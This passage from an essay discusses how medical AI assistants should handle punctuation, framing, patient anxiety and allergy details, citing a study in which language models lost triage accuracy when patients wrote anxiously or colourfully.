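| Allergy | She adds that she is allergic to penicillin | Yes | Only as far as the warning requires |

The first row needs one exception, for punctuation that changes the meaning. A missing decimal point turns 2.5 milligrams into 25, so a rule to always ignore punctuation would be dangerous in a question about doses.

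For the second, the assistant can restate both figures and give the same advice either way. The patient's wording may hint at what she thinks or how her doctor put it, but that is weak evidence, and the assistant already has the figure itself. If it suspects she has doubts, it can ask about them.

Assistants often handle worry badly. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote medical cases to make the patient sound anxious, make the patient's language more colourful, or change or remove the patient's gender. Doctors and five language models then decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the doctors on the original cases, but its accuracy fell by 10 points when the patient's language was colourful.

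The rewriting might have changed something medically important, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where most doctors gave the same answer before and after. The models' accuracy still fell by an average of 1.3 to 14.2 points. The doctors' accuracy barely changed, but that was partly because of how the cases were selected.

These results support keeping the medical advice the same when a patient merely sounds anxious. A kinder answer that explains the side effects and says when to call a doctor would still be better for her than a brisk one. But if she is worried because she would rather live with a mild infection than risk a week of nausea, that preference should count in the decision, even though the chance of a cure is still 60 percent.

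The allergy should change the advice because amoxicillin is a penicillin. The assistant should tell her not to start the course until she has spoken to her doctor about the allergy. If the doctor had recommended physiotherapy instead, her allergy would make no difference. Whether an allergy matters depends on the question, so developers can't put allergies on a permanent list of details to use or ignore. They can add test pairs in which the answer must change, such as "I am allergic to penicillin" and "I am not allergic to penicillin". A model that gives the same advice to both is dangerous, even though it is consistent.

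### Who should decide

Developers can decide for themselves how an assistant treats punctuation, as long as they check for cases where it changes the meaning, such as a decimal point, because nobody has a stake in how an assistant treats a missing question mark. Gain and loss wording is nearly as easy to decide about, because most people who consider both versions of such a problem give matching answers, and an assistant that gives a patient both the gain and loss figures leaves the patient free to weigh them.

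Doctors are the right people to judge whether a detail affects a treatment's safety or its chance of working, but they are less qualified to judge how much a week of nausea should matter to this patient. An assistant would take that decision away from her if it ignored every expression of fear, or if it always recommended less treatment to frightened people.

Labels about race and gender affect people who had no part in writing them, so those people should at least be able to see the labels and object. Demir and colleagues plan to publish their pairs of prompts but not their rating standards or how they divided the data, because they don't want to present their judgments as the truth. This is modest, but it makes the judgments harder to challenge. A company that relies on such labels in a widely used assistant could publish the policy behind them, with examples of difficult cases.

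Unlike a reward model, an assistant can also ask questions. If the patient says she is frightened of taking amoxicillin, the assistant can give her the same figures and ask why. If she replies that a similar drug once made her face swell, she may have an allergy that she didn't think to mention.
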